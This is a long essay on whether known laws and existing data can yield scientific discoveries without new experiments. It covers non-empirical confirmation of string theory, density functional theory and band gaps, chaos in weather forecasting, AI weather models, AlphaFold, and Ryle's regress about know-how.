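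Physicists can test this prediction without waiting 10³¹ years, because a thousand tonnes of water contains about 3.3 × 10³² protons. If the average lifetime is 10³¹ years, about 33 of them should decay each year. By 1983 a detector monitoring several thousand tonnes of water in an Ohio salt mine had found no sign of the decay, which put the lifetime above 6 × 10³¹ years. In 2020 the much larger Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. The simple and attractive unified theory is therefore wrong, but more complicated ones that allow longer lifetimes have not been ruled out.

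Supersymmetry is a similar disappointment on a larger scale. It pairs each known kind of particle with a heavier partner, and many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva that began its main programme in 2010, to produce some of these superpartners. The collider has found none. Physicists expected them partly because of *naturalness*, the idea that the constants in a theory should not need to be finely adjusted. Heavy particles shift the mass of the Higgs boson through quantum effects. If there are no new particles below the energies at which quantum gravity matters, the shift is enormous, and some unrelated quantity has to cancel it to about 30 digits. Superpartners would cancel most of the shift automatically if they were not much heavier than the Higgs.

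Naturalness had worked before. In 1970 physicists proposed a fourth quark, charm, because without it certain rare particle decays should have been common. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the new quark's mass at about one and a half times the proton's, and experimenters found it that November with a mass close to the estimate. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from this success. The charm argument relied on a definite symmetry. Physicists later began giving theories fine-tuning scores and calling those above some threshold implausible, but such a score depends on which quantities the analyst treats as fundamental and on how likely each value was beforehand. We observe only one universe, so no measurement can fix those probabilities.

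Profumo's distinction seems right, but it came after the collider's results. The physicists who expected superpartners also had a symmetry in mind, and most thought they were reasoning the same way as the people who had predicted the charm quark.

### Natural selection from published facts

Darwin's theory involved no equations. *Do It Like Darwin*, a 2026 essay, argues that the facts he needed were already available, and uses this to dispute the claim that AI systems cannot make scientific breakthroughs without laboratories or robot bodies. The geologist Charles Lyell had argued that slow natural processes shaped the landscape over immense periods, and breeders had turned one species of wolf into mastiffs and chihuahuas. Combining these with Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply leads to natural selection. Darwin did breed pigeons, but according to the essay,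 he had the theory by 1838 and nobody needed a new experiment or observation to reach it.

Commenters replied that Darwin was a bad example. He spent five years on HMS *Beagle* collecting specimens, and much of his evidence, including the variation among the Galápagos finches, was new to science. The essay's author had written that Darwin had not, to the author's knowledge, gathered geological evidence himself, but withdrew the claim after a commenter pointed out that geology was one of Darwin's main interests on the voyage. One commenter also objected that natural selection looks obvious only in hindsight, since many theories could have fitted the evidence available before Darwin, and the best fit might have been wrong. That commenter suggested Einstein, or Newton's work on gravity, as better examples.

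The objection about the *Beagle* doesn't refute the essay's claim, which is about what was possible, not what Darwin did. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, would have been a stronger example. In 1831, the year the *Beagle* sailed, he described natural selection in an appendix to a book on growing timber for warships. Matthew had made no voyage of discovery, and Darwin later acknowledged that Matthew had anticipated him. So a person could think of the theory using what was already known about trees, livestock and fossils.

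The hindsight objection is harder to answer. Matthew's appendix persuaded almost nobody, and readers in 1831 had no strong reason to prefer it to other speculations. Even after Darwin published his evidence, the best physics of the time seemed to contradict him. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that its crust had solidified about 100 million years ago. He later cut this to between 20 and 40 million years, which seemed far too short for natural selection. Darwin called Kelvin's views one of his "sorest troubles". The calculation was wrong because it assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. Later estimates also had to include the heat from radioactivity, which nobody discovered until 1896. A superb reasoner who had read everything in print in 1870 could well have thought of natural selection and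 then judged it unlikely.

### A biased sample

Successful predictions such as Neptune and the positron are better known than failed ones such as Vulcan and Lowell's planet, which makes reasoning before the test look more reliable than it is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that physicists propose 1,000 theories before anyone can test them, and 50 are right. Textbooks include 40 of the right ones, because students still need them, and 20 of the wrong ones, because they make good stories. Someone who learned the history from textbooks would think that two in three such theories succeed, when only one in twenty does.

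Nobody has a complete list of the theories that physicists proposed before they could be tested, so we don't know how often such theories turned out to be right. The rate must also vary a great deal with the theorist and the field. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the average physicist's record doesn't predict a much better reasoner's. But Leverrier, Dirac and Kelvin were among the best of their time, and their failures came from possibilities nobody had yet considered.

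Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends Kyle Stanford's emphasis on unconceived alternatives as an explanation of science's mixed record. The older argument from past failure, the pessimistic meta-induction, is that most of the things past theories described turned out not to exist, so the things our theories describe probably don't either. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) instead examines whether later theories kept and refined earlier theories' patterns of observable results. By that measure the record is much better. For example, Newton's idea of gravity as a force acting instantly across space is no longer part of fundamental physics, but his predictions remain a very good approximation. Both inductions can be correct, and a reasoner without new data has more reason to trust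 a tested theory's predictions than its account of what exists.

### Dawid's three arguments

Many experts in string theory have trusted it for decades without a successful test. The theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings and describes gravity along with the other forces, but its characteristic effects lie at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued since 2013 that some of the experts' trust can be rational.

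Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets aside elegance, simplicity and gut feeling, which nobody can measure and which have no clear connection to observations of the world. He relies on three arguments:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the problem and have not found one.
- **Unexpected explanation.** The theory turns out to explain things that it was not designed to explain.
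- **Track record.** Similar theories in the same field have usually passed their tests.

Each of these observations would be less surprising if few possible theories fitted the existing data. The theory that physicists have found would then be more likely to be right. It would also be more likely to solve problems it wasn't built for. If a field has 30 problems and only three possible theories, which together solve them all, each theory must solve at least ten on average. If 300 theories are possible, there is no particular reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another.

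Dawid uses "right" to mean *viable*, which is weaker than true. A viable theory agrees with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such as up to a given energy. He uses "confirmation" in the Bayesian sense of any increase in probability. Dawid states that non-empirical confirmation has never been conclusive in any science and that he does not expect it to become so in physics.

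His best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles can have mass without breaking the symmetries of the theory. Nearly all particle physicists trusted it before the Large Hadron Collider produced a Higgs boson in 2012, largely because they could find no other mechanism that worked and the theory around it had passed many tests.

### The no-alternatives argument in numbers

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for alternatives raises a theory's probability under fairly mild assumptions. A version with only two possibilities shows how the proof works. Either no alternative exists, with probability *y*, or many do. Let the theory be viable with probability *v*₀ if there are none and *v*₁ if there are many. Let the search fail with probability *f*₀ if there are none and *f*₁ if there are many. Then a failed search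 raises the probability that the theory is viable by

y(1 − y)(v₀ − v₁)(f₀ − f₁) / P(search fails)

This is positive if the reasoner is not certain how many alternatives there are, and if the existence of alternatives makes both viability and a failed search less likely. The full theorem allows for infinitely many alternatives, as long as the reasoner is not certain that there are infinitely many.

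Say that *y* is 20%, *v*₀ is 90% and *v*₁ is 10%. If there are no alternatives, the search is certain to fail. If there are many, the result depends on how hard the problem is. Scientists fail 10% of the time on a manageable problem and 90% of the time on a very hard one, and the two kinds of problem are equally likely, so *f*₁ is 50%. The chance of a failed search is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, and the formula gives

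0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.107

The theory goes from 26% to about 37%. But the failed search also raises the probability that the problem is very hard, from 50% to 77%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this rival explanation, and admit that it may gain more from the search than the theory does. The result depends heavily on *y*:

| Chance beforehand that no alternative exists | Theory is viable, before and after | Problem is very hard, before and after |
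|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8%, 11.6% | 50%, 89% |
| 20% | 26%, 37% | 50%, 77% |
| 60% | 58%, 70% | 50%, 60% |

With *y* at 1%, the theorem still holds, but the theory's probability rises by less than one percentage point. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, makes the general objection that the proof guarantees some confirmation, but possibly only a negligible amount. Menon thinks a large effect needs implausibly tuned starting probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects in an "empiricist note" that the proof cannot convince anyone who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. The assumption that difficulty is unrelated to the number of alternatives matters less, because Herzberg (2014),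 in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem without it.

Dawid's reply to Menon amounts to moving from the middle row of the table to the bottom one. A good track record can justify that move, but most of the added confidence then comes from the track record. Increasing *y* from 20% to 60% raises the theory's probability from 26% to 58% before anyone has searched for alternatives, and the failed search adds only another 12 points. Dawid says that significant non-empirical confirmation needs empirical confirmation elsewhere in the field. So even on his account, trust in an untested theory comes mainly from experiments on other theories.

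### Whose track record counts

String theory's supporters would like to count the standard model of particle physics as its track record, since string theory grew out of the same methods. Dawid admits that the comparison is difficult, because string theory is much harder and physicists understand it less well, but he thinks the theory's unexpected explanations show that physicists understand it well enough. He holds that, in general, at least two of the arguments have to work together. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) applies the same requirement to the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast.

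Supersymmetry is an awkward case for this approach. Besides helping with the Higgs mass, it offered a candidate for dark matter and made the strengths of three forces meet almost exactly at one very high energy, so it did well on unexpected explanation. It also came from a field with an excellent record. In a master's thesis, Nowry (2024) argues that the missing superpartners weaken Dawid's argument from track record. Nowry also argues that all three arguments would have supported Henri Poincaré's theory of the aether, the supposed medium for light, as well as they support string theory.

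The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival to string theory that applies quantum mechanics directly to space and time. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he agrees that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments, and mentions that Kepler trusted Copernicus before the Copernican system gave better predictions than Ptolemy's. But he denies that such arguments can make a theory reliable. String theorists call their theory "the only game in town", but loop quantum gravity's supporters say the same of theirs under different assumptions, and any theory lacks alternatives if the assumptions are narrow enough.

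Rovelli also argues that string theory has a poor track record. String theorists expected a negative cosmological constant (the measured one is positive), changes to Newton's law at distances below a millimetre, and superpartners at the Large Hadron Collider. The theory is flexible enough to survive these failures, but by Bayes' rule each should lower its probability, since a success would have raised it. Yet the string theorist Joseph Polchinski had put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli's list mixes consequences of the theory with its researchers' hopes, so the theory's probability should fall by less than he suggests, but it is hard to see how an argument from track record can leave those hopes out.

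### What evidence would count against the theory

Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, object that Dawid is "moving the goalposts" by letting theoretical discoveries increase belief in a theory when only observations should. Experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, among them SU(5) and Fred Hoyle's steady-state universe, which had no beginning. Nobody can know that a theory has no alternatives. If gravity is different in kind from the other forces, there may not even be a single theory of them all. Ellis and Silk propose that physicists ask what observation would persuade them to abandon a theory, and hold that if there is none, the theory is not scientific. They also worry that pseudoscientists could use a weaker standard to defend their own ideas.

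One of Silk's former doctoral students responded with a blog post titled *Physics is not in danger of abandoning empiricism*. Part of Ellis and Silk's complaint does misrepresent Dawid. They write that he wants physicists to take string theory as valid, when he claims only that its probability can rise. He also restricts his arguments to theories that should make testable predictions once people understand them well enough. But Ellis and Silk's question about evidence is a good one for string theory, because its supporters can always say that the superpartners are too heavy for the latest collider to produce.

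More recent work mostly leaves the final decision to experiment. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) points out that a theory that fits the data still fits it after being called finely tuned, though the label can change how much effort people think the theory deserves. *Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (2025) considers general relativity and two other theories of gravity with equivalent dynamics, and suggests that they may make different predictions because the equivalence principle plays a different role in each. It discusses non-empirical assessment but calls experimental testing "the gold standard".

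String theorists have also become more cautious. Dawid reports in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence* that they now tend to defend their work as worth pursuing rather than as probably correct. He thinks hopes of completing the theory soon were too optimistic, but that the case for it looks no weaker than it did 25 years ago. That comparison is hard to accept without qualification, because 25 years ago the theory's supporters could still expect superpartners to be found at the collider.

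String theory may not stay untested. In August 2026, King's College London announced in *String theory finally testable with power of AI* that physicists there and their collaborators had used AI tools and a popular dark matter candidate to test the extra dimensions the theory requires. String theory has many versions with differently shaped extra dimensions, so such observations could rule out some versions but not others.

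## Whether known laws can be calculated through to their consequences

Physicists have had the laws for ordinary matter since the 1920s, while string theorists are still looking for theirs. Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind a large part of physics and all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they lead to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". So a reasoner who starts from quantum mechanics doesn't need to discover how electrons behave, but still has to use those laws to calculate a boiling point, next week's weather or the shape of a protein.

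The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known statement of this hope in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knows every force in nature and where everything is at one instant, and can analyse all of it. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace thought human minds would always be infinitely far from it. He didn't ask how much computation this would take or how exactly the starting positions would have to be known, and both matter a great deal.

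### The cost of an exact calculation

In quantum mechanics, a wave function describes the electrons in a molecule or crystal. It assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Nobody can treat the electrons one at a time, because each of them repels all the others. To put a wave function into a computer, a physicist can divide space into a grid. With K grid points in each of the three directions, one electron can be in K³ places, two electrons have K³ × K³ arrangements, and N electrons have

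K³ᴺ

Describing the 10 electrons of a single water molecule on a grid with 10 points in each direction takes 10³⁰ numbers. Because electrons are identical, many of these numbers repeat, and storing each only once leaves about 3 × 10²³. That is still many times more than all the computer storage in the world could hold.

titotal, who disputed the webcam claim, works on calculations of this kind and gives table salt as an example. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so the same coarse grid needs 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For titanium dioxide, titotal assumes 1,000 electrons in the crystal's repeating unit and gets 10³⁰⁰⁰. The common form has only 76, which makes it 10²²⁸ and is no help at all.

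The most direct method requires these computing resources. Chemists have much cleverer methods that come close to the exact answer for small molecules, but the computation needed for a fully exact answer still grows exponentially with the number of electrons. A quantum computer would avoid the storage problem, since about 100 quantum bits can hold 10³⁰ numbers. titotal allows that such machines might help one day. They would still have to find the right wave function among all the possible ones, which can be very hard even for a quantum computer.

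### What density functional theory approximates

In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. On the same grid, a density takes 1,000 numbers, whether the molecule has ten electrons or a thousand. Density functional theory, or DFT, exploits this. In its usual form it adds up four energies:

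E = E(motion) + E(nuclei) + E(repulsion) + E(xc)

The first term is the energy of motion the electrons would have if they ignored each other, the second comes from their attraction to the nuclei, and the third is the repulsion within a smooth cloud of charge. A computer can calculate these three. The last, the exchange-correlation energy, covers the electrons' remaining quantum effects on one another. Hohenberg and Kohn proved that a single exact formula for it exists, the same for every material, but their proof doesn't show how to find it.

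Physicists therefore use approximate formulas called functionals. The simplest is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform electron gas with the density at that point. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, note that users have to choose among hundreds of functionals, often based on benchmark studies or experimental results. A DFT calculation may use no measurement of the material in question, but measurements of other materials have usually influenced the choice of functional.

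A perfect formula may not help much either. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed that anyone who could evaluate the exact functional efficiently could also efficiently solve a large class of problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers. So a formula that is exact for everything very probably can't be computed efficiently. Their result leaves open how accurate an efficient approximation can be for the materials people care about.

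### How far off the band gaps are

titotal's main example is the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a material can have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new crystal to within 1%, and answers that with current methods nobody can do it.

LDA typically gives about half the measured gap. A more accurate method, called GW after two quantities in its equations, allows for the way the other electrons partly screen each electron's charge. But its cost grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, compared with the third power for LDA. titotal illustrates the difference by supposing that LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons and that nothing but the powers differs:

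| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. The two best functionals tested were off by an average of about 0.5 electronvolts (eV) across about 470 materials, and the best version of GW was off by about 0.3 eV. For comparison, 1% of silicon's 1.1 eV gap is 0.011 eV. Numerical error alone in the GW calculations was as high as 0.1 eV. These calculations worked for only 101 of the 171 materials attempted, all with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit, and the whole project took several million hours of processor time.

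Some of the good results are partly luck. For diamond, the best method gives a gap of 5.64 eV, and the measured value is 5.5 eV. Großmann and colleagues explain that the method leaves out the atoms' vibrations, which lower diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV, and that it also tends to give gaps that are too small. The two errors nearly cancel. In copper chloride the vibrations matter little, so the underestimate remains, and the calculation gives 2.84 eV instead of 3.4 eV.

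But sometimes the error is in the measurement. One experiment had put the gap of barium oxide at 4.8 eV, whereas the calculation gave 4.07 and two older experiments had found about 4.10 and 4.04. The sample that gave 4.8 eV seems to have had carbonate on its surface. For beryllium selenide, the benchmark listed 5.5 eV, the calculation gave 3.98, and a different kind of measurement gave 3.8. So part of the average error of 0.3 eV must come from the experiments.

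These cases show that calculations can be used to check measurements, as well as the reverse. Measurement is still necessary, because the reason to trust the calculation over one reading for barium oxide is that the same method had agreed with measurements of many other materials.

### Whether a better theorist could do better

Several people who commented on titotal's post thought it proved too little. One asked whether human theorists could be near the limit even for diamond, since a clever theorist who cared only about diamond could probably find an approximation tailored to it. The same commenter added that Magnus Carlsen would beat an ordinary player even though he doesn't play mathematically perfect chess. Another pointed out that results about hard problems usually concern a whole class of cases. For example, it can be easy to find the shortest route through a particular set of cities,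 even though no known method does so quickly for every possible set.

Both replies are good, and they limit what titotal can conclude. The computation needed for exact answers grows exponentially, so nobody will get them by brute force. Accuracy to within 1% may still be possible, and titotal accepts that nobody knows where the limit lies. But the chess comparison is imperfect. A chess player only needs to be better than the opponent, which is easier when the opponent is weak, while somebody designing a solar cell needs a number close enough to the true one.

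Progress has also continued. titotal later described a conference where one group presented a specially designed functional that used no machine learning and had an average band-gap error of only 0.07 eV.

Machine-learned functionals had a poor start. When other researchers tried DM21, which DeepMind published in 2021, on compounds of transition metals such as iron, the calculation failed to settle on an answer in about 30% of cases. A colleague of titotal's suspects that learned functionals generally have this problem. A DFT program searches for the density with the lowest energy, and a learned functional can make the energy so bumpy that the search gets stuck.

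Microsoft's Skala, the functional that Luise and colleagues describe, is a much stronger attempt. They trained a neural network on about 400,000 energy differences between molecules, which they had calculated with slow, near-exact methods. They then trained it on the densities it produced when running inside a DFT program, which should help with the problem that DM21 had. On a standard set of tests for molecules made of main-group elements (roughly, those other than transition metals), its average error is 2.8 kilocalories per mole. That is lower than the error of the leading "hybrid" functionals, which need more computation.

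Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier would make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 100. Skala still relies on an older formula for the weak attraction between distant electrons. Predicting molecular energies is also a different test from predicting the band gaps of crystals. But Skala's training data came from calculation, so adding more takes computer time and no new experiments, and its accuracy has improved as the training set has grown. This supports the view that people can work out more of the consequences of the laws they already have.

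### A question no general method can answer

One commenter objected that titotal says "incomputable" when "too slow to compute" would be accurate. At least one question in physics is uncomputable in the strict sense. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine for every quantum system whether it has a spectral gap, which is a gap between the lowest energy of the whole system and the next one up. The spectral gap is related to the band gap but is not the same.

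The proof concerns infinite flat grids of quantum particles in which each particle affects only its neighbours. Cubitt and colleagues showed how to encode a computer program in the forces between neighbours, so that whether the grid has a spectral gap depends on whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A general method for deciding whether these grids have a spectral gap would be such an algorithm, so no such method exists.

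This rules out one procedure that works for everything. It doesn't put any particular real material out of reach, just as Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from seeing that a program which prints one word will stop. Physicists have proved that some model systems have a gap and that others don't. The grids in the proof are also very contrived, with an enormous number of possible states for each particle. (For any fixed set of mathematical axioms, there are particular grids for which those axioms settle the question neither way, but these are just as contrived.)

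Real crystals are also finite, so a computer could in principle find their gaps, though this would take the exponential amount of computation described above. In practice, the theorem matters more as a warning about a common shortcut. Physicists often calculate the properties of small pieces of a material and extrapolate to large ones, but in some of Cubitt and colleagues' grids, the pieces behave one way up to an enormous size and then change completely, with no earlier sign.

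### Chaos and the growth of errors

Laplace's intellect also needs to know the present state of things. titotal points out that someone who could solve the equations exactly still couldn't state the band gap of a block of silicon without knowing its impurities, pressure and temperature. Silicon's band gap shrinks by about 4% between absolute zero and room temperature, so leaving out the temperature alone would ruin a prediction meant to be accurate to 1%.

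Usually a good description of the starting state is enough, because small errors stay small, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. Suppose, for example, that a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly doubled, and anything before the decimal point is dropped each time. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the results are 0.600 and 0.632 after five steps, but 0.600 and 0.112 after nine.

In general, a small initial error δ grows to about δ × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, then the forecast lasts until δ × e^(λt) = Δ, which gives

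t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely increases the time t by (1/λ) ln 1000. An error doubles in a time of (1/λ) ln 2, and 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, so the increase is about ten doubling times. Another thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten more.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues against Laplace that even if the future follows exactly from the present, approximate knowledge of the present doesn't give approximate knowledge of the future for long. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, and an error the width of an atom has to double only 53 times to reach the width of a large storm, about 1,000 kilometres. They conclude that performance on some tasks has a low limit that no amount of intelligence can raise.

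Heninger and Johnson use weather as their main example. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days and have improved steadily, but according to them, after about 10 days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the usual climate of the place. This is because a forecast that has lost all connection with the real weather is like a day picked at random from the same month. If σ² is the average squared difference between a day's temperature and the monthly average, then the squared difference between two random days is 2σ² on average. Always guessing the monthly average gives an average squared error of σ².

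The formula overstates how predictable weather is. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere grow much faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes four days (an invented figure) to spread from features half the size of a storm to the whole storm, and each smaller step takes 0.63 times as long as the next larger one. However small the features where the error starts, the steps add up to at most 4/(1 − 0.63), or about 11 days. If Lorenz was right, even an almost perfect measurement can't extend a forecast past a fixed limit.

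Much about chaotic systems remains predictable. In the doubling example, nearly any starting number leads to a sequence that spends a tenth of its steps in each tenth of the range. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Errors also grow very slowly in some chaotic systems. In the orbits of the inner planets, they take millions of years to grow, so Leverrier could safely ignore them. Heninger and Johnson add that in some messier systems even the statistics change unpredictably, though a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed.

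Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about brains, though they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody knows whether a whole brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty into different actions. Their view is plausible, but the evidence from single neurons doesn't settle it, because a brain might average out much of the noise in its parts. Many things people do, such as going to work on a Monday, are easy to predict without simulating any neurons.

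### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting also allows a direct comparison between calculating from laws and learning from data. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion for the air. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. The physics-based model should do better on unprecedented extremes, because the equations apply equally to weather that has never happened.

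*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' main physics-based model. The test cases came from 2018 and 2020 and broke local monthly records for heat, cold or wind from 1979 to 2017. They included more than 160,000 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models mostly beat the physics-based model on ordinary days but did worse on the record-breaking cases, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

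Two studies from October 2026 dispute that explanation. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study each gave a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimize squared error, which is best done by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 37, 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 degrees, and that the record is 40. The forecast that minimizes squared error is 39, although there is a 29% chance of a new record. On days when the record falls, that forecast will be 2.5 degrees too low on average, even though the forecaster knew the exact probabilities. A single run of a physics-based model doesn't average in this way, so it can forecast 42.

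A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the new heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

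Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and found the same for heat and cold. The AI advantage grew for heat as the records fell by larger margins, but it faded for wind. They also found that rankings of single forecasts could reverse depending on which reconstruction of past weather they used as the truth. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) re-examined GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, measuring how much information their forecasts contained once they were properly converted into probabilities. GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings, including for records.

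On the best current evidence, AI ensembles predict record heat better than physics-based models, and much of the apparent ceiling came from comparing averages with single runs. This is a striking result for learning from existing data, since nobody gave the networks the equations. But their main training data, a reconstruction called ERA5, combines observations with a physics-based model, and the forecasts start from similar reconstructions. Their advantage also shrinks at longer range, as one would expect if chaos limits both kinds of model. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), its model can give an extra day of warning, which is very useful but far short of the complete prediction of the future that Laplace imagined.

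### What AlphaFold did and did not calculate

Several commenters thought that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, already refuted titotal's kind of argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that trying all the shapes would take far too long. If each of 100 amino acids can take three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possibilities. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments could measure them, although Levinthal's point could have suggested that no computer ever would.

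The commenters are right that a huge number of possibilities doesn't prove that a problem is intractable. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, so they don't try every shape. Evolution has presumably favoured chains that fold reliably, which would make natural proteins easier cases than chains in general. titotal replied that two problems in different fields need not be equally hard. Another commenter thought band gaps were more deeply quantum-mechanical than protein folding, since researchers can often model a protein as balls joined by springs.

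AlphaFold 2 also predicts protein structures without solving the equations of physics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined experimentally over half a century, mostly by scattering X-rays off protein crystals. It also compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the pattern of mutations gives information about the shape. AlphaFold can predict a new protein's structure without a new experiment because so many earlier experiments had already revealed similar structures.

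AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a standard test, it placed about three quarters of the small molecules within two ten-billionths of a metre of their correct positions. But it predicts only a static structure, not how a protein moves or how quickly it folds. For one family of proteins that are open when empty and closed when a drug is attached, it predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicts a definite structure for stretches of protein that have none.

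In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether such systems had learned the underlying physics. They took an enzyme that binds the molecule ATP and, on the computer, replaced every amino acid lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of what holds ATP in place, but AlphaFold 3 still put it in the same spot. The program seems to have relied on the enzyme's resemblance to proteins in its training data, which works very well for similar proteins but is unreliable for one that has been deliberately altered.

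Repeating this success with materials would require a comparable amount of data. The essay *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* argues that collecting enough high-quality measurements could take decades. Skala suggests a faster route for properties that slow calculations already get right, since a computer can produce the training examples. For band gaps, however, even the slow calculations are off by about 0.3 eV, and a network trained on them would learn their errors.

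## Knowing about something and knowing enough to do it

Suppose a computer could predict the band gap of every possible crystal to within 1%. Anyone who wanted to make solar cells from the best one would still have to grow it, and a list of band gaps contains no instructions for that. Reasoning might supply those too, if people can deduce procedures the way they deduce facts. But one can consistently think that a good enough reasoner could work out almost everything about a crystal and would still fail on the first attempt to grow it.

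### Ryle's regress and the replies to it

The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that know-how is not a stock of facts. He was attacking the idea that to act intelligently is to consult some truths and then do what they recommend. His main argument, with a chess player as the example, runs like this:

1. Suppose a player moves intelligently only if she first thinks about a suitable rule.
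2. Thinking about rules is also something people do well or badly. She might think of a rule for endgames during the opening.
3. So before she can think about the right rule, she has to think about another rule, for choosing rules.
4. The same applies to that rule, and she never gets to move.

Ryle also borrowed a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A student understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. More premises won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw an inference. If Ryle is right, even deduction depends on know-how, and a reasoner who had only facts could not prove a theorem.

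The usual reply to the regress is to deny its first step. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, and do so without thinking about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson built on this in 2001, arguing that only intentional actions require know-how and that a fact can come to mind unintentionally, so the regress stops. This seems a good answer to the regress, though it doesn't show that know-how consists of facts.

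According to Stanley and Williamson, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. The obvious objection is that a learner could know this and still be unable to swim. They replied that such a learner knows the fact, but not under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics suspect that this phrase just means know-how, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more definite by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the machine can already carry out. On her view, somebody grasps swimming practically if they grasp it as a combination of movements they can make.

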